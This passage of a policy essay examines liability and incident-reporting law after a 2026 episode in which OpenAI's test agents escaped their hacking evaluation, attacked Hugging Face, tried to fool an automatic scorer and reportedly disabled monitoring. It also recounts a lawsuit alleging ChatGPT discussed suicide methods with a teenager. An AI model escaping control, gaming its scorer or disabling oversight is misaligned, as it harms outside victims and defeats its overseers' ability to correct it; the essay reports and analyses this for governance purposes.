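LASST also relies on AB 316, a state law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without such a rule, making a product more autonomous might give a company a better excuse.

AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents acted by themselves, but LASST must still prove every part of its claim, including that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Defendants can also still argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame.

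The complaint therefore concentrates on what OpenAI knew. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. LASST's best evidence is probably the alarm of 27 June, after which staff let the test continue. But that alarm came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so a court would have to decide whether knowing about one kind of misbehaviour makes a company responsible for the next.

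OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious. It may also challenge LASST's standing, because section 502 gives its own right to sue to owners and lessees of computers or data who suffer a loss. Hugging Face would fit that description more easily than LASST.

### Carelessness and defective products

A plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused a loss that the law recognises. The defendant need not have wanted the danger or even noticed it. OpenAI's own account of the warning signs it missed contains much of what a plaintiff would need to show that the company fell short of reasonable care.

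OpenAI might reply that other leading laboratories had the same problem, much as it has told critics in public. A court could accept that as evidence of ordinary practice, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeal court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about, even though most tugs did not carry one.

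A harder question is whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer could say that nobody had imagined 700 agents cooperating through an improvised message board. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence and AI agents, argues that developers should not escape liability because the path to the harm was new, complex or obscure. That seems right for a hacking test, because a break-in is the obvious risk of testing how well a model can break into systems, even if the exact route was a surprise.

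The kind of loss may be a greater obstacle, because courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial harm. In 2019 California's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, since the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. Hugging Face may have spent a good deal on investigators and repairs and still struggle to recover the money through a negligence claim. A patient who received the wrong treatment because an agent had deleted a hospital record would have a much easier claim.

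Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the laboratories to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. That describes negligence, but the law on tigers is stricter. In most American states, the owner of a wild animal must pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was securely locked. This is *strict liability*, legal responsibility without proof of intent or carelessness, and courts also apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. No settled rule classifies the testing of AI agents as such an activity.

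Product liability can also be strict for some defects, but it generally applies to products a company has put on the market. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. An agent that a billing firm had bought would fit that requirement better, if the court accepted that software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeal court could rule on whether software is a product.

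### Proposals to make suing easier

Ohm told Liu that existing laws on negligence, product liability and deceptive practices may already cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but that applying them would produce "a lot of confusing case law". He asked senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The intrusion would fall outside that rule because no one has shown that it caused any of these harms.

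Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, put his own view in shopkeepers' terms: "if you break it, you pay for it". His bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, is more cautious than the slogan. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes how the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA:

- An operator would be liable for knowing that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.
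- A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack.

Both could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government.

The bill's provision on developers would change the law on accidents the most. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a prosecutor would no longer need to find someone who intended the break-in. Prison for carelessness is unusual in American law, but there is precedent for criminal liability with even less fault. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, on the grounds that he had the authority to fix the problem.

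Hawley and Murphy had introduced the bill by 1 October, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The administration is not offering the companies immunity, however. Tucker reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told lawmakers he opposed the "liability exemption" that he said the laboratories wanted.

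Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* by Wu (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends, will have to be reintroduced.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, also thinks current law falls short. His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents* (2026) calls for three changes to hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In a 2024 paper, he noted that courts award ordinary damages for the harm that happened, which may be small after a near miss. A real catastrophe could bankrupt the company long before it had paid everyone. He proposed punitive damages in the smaller cases, to charge companies for the larger risk they had taken.

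### The FTC and the tool

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, does not need to prove intent. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, even if the company believed it.

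The FTC has used this power when someone else committed the crime. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC sued Wyndham for poorly protecting guests' card details. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead because a company can be responsible for a foreseeable theft by someone else. On the facts of July 2026, that precedent fits Hugging Face at least as well as OpenAI, since hackers broke into Hugging Face.

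Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, made a simpler argument for holding AI companies responsible at a Reuters event on 25 September. He objected to talking about agents as if they were people, which he saw as a way for companies to avoid blame. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. In Stone's terms, Ferguson treats the agent as a mechanical cause and looks for the person behind it.

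The argument is strongest when a person ordered what the agent did. But OpenAI told its agents to solve a hacking test, and they attacked an unrelated company. A tool that does something its owner never asked for is usually faulty, and courts then consider negligence or defects. Ferguson's remark identifies who should answer for the agent, but it doesn't establish what they did wrong.

Ferguson had been more protective of AI companies two years earlier. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. Some subscribers had used it to generate reviews in bulk. Ferguson dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he objected that the FTC was penalising the maker of a general-purpose tool because other people might use it to deceive, without proof of the substantial injury that a finding of unfairness requires.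 In late 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC cancelled the order against Rytr.

The two positions can be reconciled because in both cases Ferguson puts the responsibility on whoever was using the tool. Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face. In 2026 there was also a real victim and much more political pressure to act. All three differences could explain why the FTC moved, but Ferguson's words alone are not enough to tell which mattered most.

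The FTC's inquiry became public at the end of September. Zweifel-Keegan reports that it covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and is examining safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

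The FTC can compel documents and testimony before it knows whether anyone broke the law. Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. But the FTC generally keeps what it learns confidential unless it brings a case. It also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Instead, it gets an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

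Zweifel-Keegan also thinks the FTC could enforce the "morally binding" commitments that six companies made at the White House. A broken promise to the public can be deceptive even when the promise was voluntary. If the FTC took that view, a company that refused an auditor could face legal consequences.

### California sues over the tests

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion, apparently making California the first state to do so. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or other common rights, and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and, like Section 5, generally requires no proof of intent.

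California Attorney General Bonta may be alleging more than he has to prove. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that he counted 80 known incidents involving loss of control and called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented", but Bonta presents it as a risk the company chose to take, a tactic that fits Stone's account.

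He also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint uses the company's own publications as evidence, including its disclosure in October that agents had disabled monitoring. Publishing failures gives investigators evidence, but a company that advertises its safety work can also mislead people by leaving its failures out.

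Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, take away profits from the practices he objects to and impose civil penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to its technical report and new safeguards. If Bonta wins, a state court could supervise how a laboratory tests its models, a job no American regulator has.

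### When the company blames the user

Misuse can also be a defence. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim that the chatbot was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, and that the company was negligent. They say ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In October they amended the complaint to allege intentional misconduct, accusing OpenAI of weakening its rules on conversations about self-harm.

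OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It denied causing Adam's death and argued that, if anything could be called a cause, his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT had contributed. Its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and barred all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines have asked for a jury trial.

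Product law uses "misuse" more broadly than AI researchers do. It can mean any use the maker did not intend, including a careless one, and the person harmed is often the user. Makers must allow for much of this misuse; a chair maker, for example, should expect people to stand on the chairs. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and if it should count as the sole cause of the harm.

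OpenAI's terms may hurt its defence as much as they help, because a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that the company expected some people to try. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. If a jury accepts that, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the use was unforeseeable.

The defence could still reduce what OpenAI pays. California juries can divide responsibility between a defective product and the person who used it, and cut the damages to match. AB 316, which stops companies from blaming the AI, would still let them blame the user in later cases.

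The defence that a user broke the terms of service is less useful against state lawsuits, because those suits concern what a company did to the public as a whole. By November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice, Boone reports. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. The Florida Attorney General's complaint uses the state's deceptive-practices law and seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". To hold him liable on that basis, Florida must prove that state of mind, but it does not have to show that every user followed the terms of service.

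## Laws triggered by harm or capability

Lawsuits over AI usually depend on what somebody meant, knew or should have known. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that give a public body authority over an AI company before anyone has settled that question. These laws can apply simply because a company has trained a powerful enough model, or because an AI system has contributed to a serious enough harm.

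### The models Europe supervises

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and has applied in stages since. Its strictest rules on models cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3 describes this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could spread widely, damaging health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents.

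The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains how a developer of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. The code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory has to examine:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
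- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Loss of control mostly involves accidents, and cyber offence and manipulation mostly involve misuse, while the weapons category expressly covers both. The Hugging Face intrusion could be classified as either loss of control or cyber offence. In Europe, that choice affects which safeguards a developer should adopt, but the Commission's AI Office supervises all four categories.

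The code also does not sharply separate safety from security inside the company. Its definition of "insider threats" covers hostile operations by people or AI models, and also includes accidental leaks of a model. The same precautions therefore have to work against spies, careless employees and models that try to copy themselves.

### Serious incidents and foreseeable misuse

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident", without reference to intent, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

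The Act uses "misuse" broadly, as product law does. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use outside a system's intended purpose that could be expected from how people behave or how the system interacts with other systems, including other AI. The term covers fraud as well as a tired nurse relying on a scheduling tool for medical advice. Article 9 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, to plan for such misuse as well as normal use. Schuett, writing about the draft Act, described Article 9 as a backup for risks that remain after a maker has met the Act's other requirements.

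The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on incident reports for high-risk systems, applies the same idea to harm that has already happened. It treats a system as malfunctioning if the system fails during foreseeable misuse as well as during its intended use, so a maker could not avoid reporting a death just because the user had ignored the manual.

If the hospital in the earlier example were in Lyon, the loss of 40,000 patient records could be a serious incident whether or not a criminal had ordered it. The classification would depend on whether the loss seriously harmed patients or breached their data protection rights.

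Signatories of the code must send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The root cause analysis can follow later, and the final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. So the regulator should hear about an event while its cause is still unknown, whereas a prosecutor might wait for evidence of a crime.

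The Commission has also published a reporting template. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little more willing to file.

### What the AI Office can do

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the enforcement powers from least to most severe. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is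 higher.

An American agency would need several statutes to do all that. But the European Commission says it prefers private "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases they don't resolve. It also has few staff for either. The Next Web counted 36 in the responsible unit when the powers took effect, and Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030.

Parliament and the member states changed the Act just before enforcement began. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendments to 27 July 2026. They postpone many of the duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and expand the AI Office's role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Christoph explains that under the proposal, the Office alone would supervise AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Office would therefore supervise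 an assistant that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority could supervise another company's assistant built on the same model. The amendments did not change the date for the Office's powers over models.

Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, whatever the motive of the person who causes the harm. Targeting software that only an army uses is outside the Act even if it fails by accident, and a commercial model is still covered even if a hostile state misuses it. National governments also remain responsible for national security, so a French or German intelligence service could investigate the same attack. The exclusion prevents the AI Office from overseeing the security agencies' systems. Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a role in assessing other organisations' systems,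 but the exclusion gives these agencies no such role.

### Brussels and the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI publicly disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, 12 days before the Commission could begin enforcing the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says OpenAI also told the AI Office.

The Commission did act, though so far only with the mildest of its powers. On 24 August the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over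 agents that hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, reports that the Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these events, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The dispute arises because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". That could exclude the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. The code of practice covers a model's "entire lifecycle", but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

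The Act's separate exclusion for research and testing does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. But Article 3 describes real-world testing as something a developer does outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI meant its test to stay inside. Whether the exclusion applies may therefore depend on where OpenAI intended its agents to operate, even though the Act otherwise ignores intent.

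Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The companies also seem unsure about what they must report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* covers OpenAI's report on a disused website that its agents took over in the spring to exchange messages. The Commission would not say when it received the report, although the Act requires reports "without undue delay". OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

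### California's imaginary human

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European figure. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

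- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or, "if the conduct had been committed by a human", would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The clause about an imaginary human lets California use categories from criminal law without identifying a human offender. Paul Ohm did much the same at the Senate hearing when he replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But murder and theft normally depend on what the offender intended, and the law doesn't specify what state of mind to imagine. Suppose an agent told to save electricity cuts the power to a hospital ward and patients die. A person who did that carelessly might be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on the clause's list,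 while a person who wanted the patients dead would be guilty of murder. Somebody applying the clause would have to decide which of these people the agent resembles. This problem doesn't arise for cyberattacks, which the clause covers without comparing the agent to a human.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
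2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
3. loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deception clause applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Laboratories try to provoke deception in tests, and without this exception they would have to report the tests that succeeded.

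Reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Larger developers must also send the Office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company.

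A disaster agency is well suited to receive incident reports under a law that does not depend on motive, since it responds to a fire the same way whether lightning or an arsonist started it. But it cannot punish a developer. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and only if the developer has annual revenue above $500 million. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

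### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident instead, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

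Reports under New York's RAISE Act will go to a different recipient, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can also write rules. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that the office will enforce parts of the law against large developers and the state attorney general will enforce others. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if somebody's life is in imminent danger, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that they must state whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

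Two states define the same kind of incident in nearly the same words, but one assigns it to a disaster agency and the other, New York, to a financial regulator. The definition therefore cannot explain the difference. New York may have made its choice simply because the regulator already had experience inspecting and fining large companies.

### The intrusion under each definition

Whether these laws apply to the July 2026 incident depends heavily on their thresholds. The agents are known to have escaped their test, taken credentials, data and private code from Hugging Face, and tried to fool the automatic scorer. Nobody died or suffered a known injury.

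| Definition | What fits | What stands in the way | Report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: death or serious harm to health | Nothing known | Nobody was hurt | No |
| EU: disruption of critical infrastructure | Perhaps Hugging Face's servers | The disruption was not irreversible | No |
| EU: breach of fundamental rights obligations | Stolen credentials and data | They must include protected personal data | Possibly |
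| EU: serious harm to property | Compromised servers, copied code | "Serious" has no fixed meaning | Possibly |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | The break-in itself | The Act's own definition overrides the code | Probably, within five days |
| SB 53: access to or theft of weights | Nothing known | No death or injury | No |
| SB 53: a catastrophic risk come true | An unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from control | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
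| SB 53: loss of control | The escape | No death or injury | No |
| SB 53: deception of the developer | The attempt to fool the scorer | The testing exception, and proof of increased catastrophic risk | Arguably, within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | Not yet in force | No |

The European answers hold only if the Act covers the research model. If it does, the clearest duty comes from the voluntary code. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its models were involved, so the code's first report would have been due by 25 July. But cybersecurity breaches are not among the four harms in Article 3 of the Act, and under the code, the Act's definitions prevail. A company could therefore argue that a break-in with no serious effect on health, rights, infrastructure or property was not a serious incident.

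Whether California's law is triggered depends on its deception clause. The clause's exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply that fooling an automatic scorer is cheating on a test and does not subvert controls. It could also deny that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgement first, and because reports are confidential, outsiders may never learn what it decided.

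*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that this is the only one of California's triggers that does not require confirmed harm. The paper argues for reporting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the risk and its results. For example, a laboratory may know that somebody has stolen its model but be unable to see what the thief does with it.

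There is a reasonable case for high reporting thresholds, because capable agents break their limits often enough that a small office could receive more reports than it can handle. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). But a threshold of death or injury suits a factory better than a computer network, where an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone is physically hurt.

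Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, including the EU, and found the EU's approach unusual. The jurisdictions' rules restrict what a person does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". Most governments gave responsibility for AI to bodies that already regulated the companies using it, and four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. This supports the view that regulators' powers often exist before a risk is described.

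### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so an official can announce a policy on AI *anquan* without choosing between accidents and attacks. If vocabulary determines who has authority, authority over accidents and attacks should be less divided in China than in English-speaking countries.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, led six other bodies in issuing the 2023 rules on generative AI. A company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms if a service it offers to the public can influence opinion or "mobilise society". This is a capability trigger, though a very different one from the NSA's test of hacking skill. A standards committee guided by the regulator has also published an AI safety framework that covers both technical failures and harmful uses.

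China's reporting rules for cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, are similarly broad. They cover harm to networks from attacks, software faults, human causes and events beyond anyone's control, with deadlines that depend on the incident's severity and who runs the network. CrowdStrike's faulty update would easily have met that definition, but the American reporting law would probably exclude it.

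Authority is still divided outside the internet regulator's jurisdiction. The police investigate crime, and the Ministry of State Security deals with espionage. China's emergency law separates accidents from "social security incidents", which include terrorist attacks, even though their name contains the word *anquan*. Who investigates an industrial accident depends on the number of victims. Under rules from 2007, a county government handles an accident with one or two deaths, and the State Council, China's cabinet, takes charge when at least 30 people die.

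Chinese experts also distinguish between the risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference in China, lists "Misuse and Criminal Risks" separately from "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", which mainly concern loss of control, deception and self-replication (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). According to the report, misuse is already causing harm, but the conditions that might lead to catastrophe remain poorly understood.

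Researchers disagree about whether China has a reporting duty for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists China and the EU as the only jurisdictions with one for general-purpose systems as of July 2025. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists only the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. The second list covers only AI-specific rules, so it would leave out a broad cybersecurity rule that also applies to AI.

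Having one word for both safety and security seems to make it easier to write one rule for faults and attacks, but it has not produced one authority. Much of the division of authority depends instead on severity, the type of activity and the government's concern with public opinion. German also uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both meanings, and Germany still has separate bodies for product safety and counter-espionage.

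### Federal bills after the intrusion

The United States has no federal law like SB 53. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would create one, and none of the main ones requires proof that a person intended harm.

| Proposal | Trigger | Strongest power and who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | A risky model | The government could restrict it or shut it down |
| Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October | An imminent catastrophic risk | The government could block a model if it convinced a court |
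| Dario Amodei's outline, November | Risky training at a frontier laboratory | The government could block the training |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | A company's failure to meet its safety duties | Civil penalties |

The first of these is the bill described in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would give the government the most direct control over a model, but its reporting duty excludes structured testing, where the Hugging Face intrusion began.

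Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, has a much narrower trigger: the government would have to persuade a judge that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. It would have had trouble doing so for OpenAI's hacking tests in early July 2026. After the escape, it would have had better evidence but could have prevented less of the harm. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

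A few weeks later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. The wait would depend only on what the new model can do. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge is hard to dismiss because the company also wrote a bill, although Anthropic would have to follow the same rules as everyone else.

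The SAFE AI Act outline comes from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would require companies to publish safety frameworks, follow them, and disclose how much of their research they let AI do, Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. A company that broke its own framework would be liable even if no harm had resulted.

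Which body should take the lead is less settled than the triggers. At a House hearing on 2 December, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted companies to report serious incidents to "any relevant federal regulators", which leaves open who would take charge. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute preferred to rely on existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. Chilson argued that the break-ins resulted from human decisions, because people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. In Deborah Stone's terms this is an inadvertent cause, and Chilson's remedy for it was a duty of reasonable care. An official who saw the same events as models evading human control might instead ask for power over the models.

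### An investigation board for AI

None of these laws and bills would create an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board. The EU code leaves the root cause analysis to the company, and California's Office of Emergency Services receives a report but has no laboratory of AI engineers to check it.

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued for independent oversight of "faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms", a phrase that covers both accidents and misuse. The next year he proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. The idea has gained support since the summer of 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an oversight body, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*.

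However, oversight and investigation are better handled by separate bodies. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, partly because an investigator may have to criticise the regulator. If a regulator approved a test of AI agents and the agents then escaped, its staff would be poorly placed to judge whether the approval was a mistake.

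A law creating such a board would have to define carefully which events it can investigate. American aviation rules define an accident by death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and an "incident" as anything else that affects or could affect safety. The National Transportation Safety Board can therefore investigate a near miss. An AI board restricted to deaths and injuries would have had no authority over the Hugging Face intrusion. If the board had to investigate every agent that broke its limits, it would soon have more cases than its staff could handle, so it would need discretion to choose the ones investigators could learn the most from.

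It would also need the power to preserve logs and demand access to models, which the Cyber Safety Review Board never had. Creating it by statute would make it harder for a new administration to dismiss its members in a day, as happened to that board in January 2025.

Finally, an AI board would need a rule for working with the FBI, because an escaped agent looks like a hacker at first. If that rule copied the aviation rule, the FBI could have taken the lead on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the break-in. The aviation rule has no procedure for handing the lead back. A better version would return the lead to the board automatically once investigators found that no person had ordered the attack. The board would then have taken over on 21 July, while the agents' records were still recent, and OpenAI would no longer have been free to choose which dates its investigators could examine.

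## Risks that are neither accident nor misuse

An investigation board could start work on an event before anyone knew whether a person had intended it. Some people who study AI risk go further and doubt that intention is a good way to sort these harms. They worry, for example, about a company that knows its model is dangerous but releases it because a competitor is about to release one.

### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

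Krueger made this objection in January 2023 on the forum LessWrong, in a post about existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He expected such a disaster to come from negligence by people who should have known better. Calling it an accident, he argued, excuses them by suggesting that nobody could have seen it coming. Calling it misuse suggests a supervillain, but he thought that almost nobody wants to destroy the world and that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

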